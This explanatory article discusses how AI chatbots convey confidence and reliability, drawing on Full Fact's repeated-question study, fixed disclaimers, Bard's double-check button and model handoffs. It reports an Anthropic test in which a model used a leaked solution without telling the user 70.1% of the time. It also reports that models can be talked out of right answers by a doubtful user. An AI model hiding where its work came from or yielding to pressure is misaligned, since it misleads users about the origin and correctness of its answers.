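Outsiders need to check the products, even when companies run their own tests. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a project that does this, run by the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact. The team asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, or about 1,540 answers from each chatbot if none was missed. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

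The team marked answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency included whether a chatbot communicated uncertainty, cited good sources and acknowledged its limitations. Consistency meant giving materially the same answer over time and across different wordings of the question.

The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive subjects. But they sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. They also attributed claims to sources inconsistently. Their answers were clearly inconsistent in a few cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

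Several models also gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A confidence score might not help with this error, because a model may reasonably have 95% confidence in a rule that is correct for England when the person asking lives in Scotland. A useful warning would state the answer's scope ("this applies in England") rather than the chance that it is true. Sadi and colleagues found the same kind of omission in answers to incomplete questions.

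Someone who asks a chatbot once can't see that it would have answered differently the next day. Full Fact could see this because it repeated its questions, much as an application can estimate confidence from several answers. The comparison isn't exact, because a chatbot's search results or underlying model can change overnight, and an answer should change when the facts do.

### What appears on the screen?

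The most common warning is a fixed line saying that the assistant can make mistakes. The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps all displayed one in 2025, and none of them put a confidence score beside its answers by default. A fixed warning is the least informative kind because, like a hedge added to every answer, it can't help a user choose which answers to check.

Google came closer to marking individual claims in 2023, when it gave Bard, the forerunner of the Gemini app, a button that compared an answer with search results. It highlighted a statement in green if the search found similar content, and in orange if it found conflicting content or nothing relevant. The colours showed agreement with web pages, not the chance that a statement was right, and users had to request the check. Still, the check showed them which statements needed attention and linked to pages where they could read more.

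Source links can serve some of the same purpose if the assistant reports where its answer came from. Full Fact's finding on attribution suggests that assistants vary in this, and a test by Anthropic shows a related problem in coding. Anthropic gave Claude programming tasks when a solution was already somewhere in the files. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. A user who saw the working code might think it was the model's own solution and not know there was an original to compare it with.

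Some products also let users choose how much effort the model puts into an answer. The August update to ChatGPT gave subscribers on two paid plans a slider for this. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) describes a similar setting that trades quality against cost and speed. More effort may produce a better answer, but it isn't a measure of confidence. In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, extra effort didn't clearly improve GPT-5's calibration.

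A deployed assistant may also pass a conversation to a different model. When Claude Fable 5.1's safety filters detect certain topics in cybersecurity, biology or AI research, an older Claude model takes over. The switch is triggered by the risk of misuse, not low confidence, but a developer who displays a confidence score and has tested it only on Fable 5.1 won't know whether it is accurate for the older model's answers.

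### Asking the assistant what it doubts

A user can always type "Which parts of that are you unsure about?" and will normally get a reply. The app doesn't need to have computed a confidence beforehand, because the reply is more generated text. The reply may still be useful, since a direct question gives the model another chance to include a caveat that it had treated as important but left out.

The reply may be unreliable for two reasons. First, the answer is already in the conversation as the model's own, which raised stated confidence in tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. Second, the question can sound like an objection. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues found that models gave opposing advice too much weight, so a user who sounds doubtful might talk the assistant out of a right answer.

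A more reliable check is to ask the original question again in a new conversation. If the answers differ, the user has good reason to look for a source. For a date, a dose or a legal rule, the user is better off asking for the source passage and reading it, even if the answers agree.
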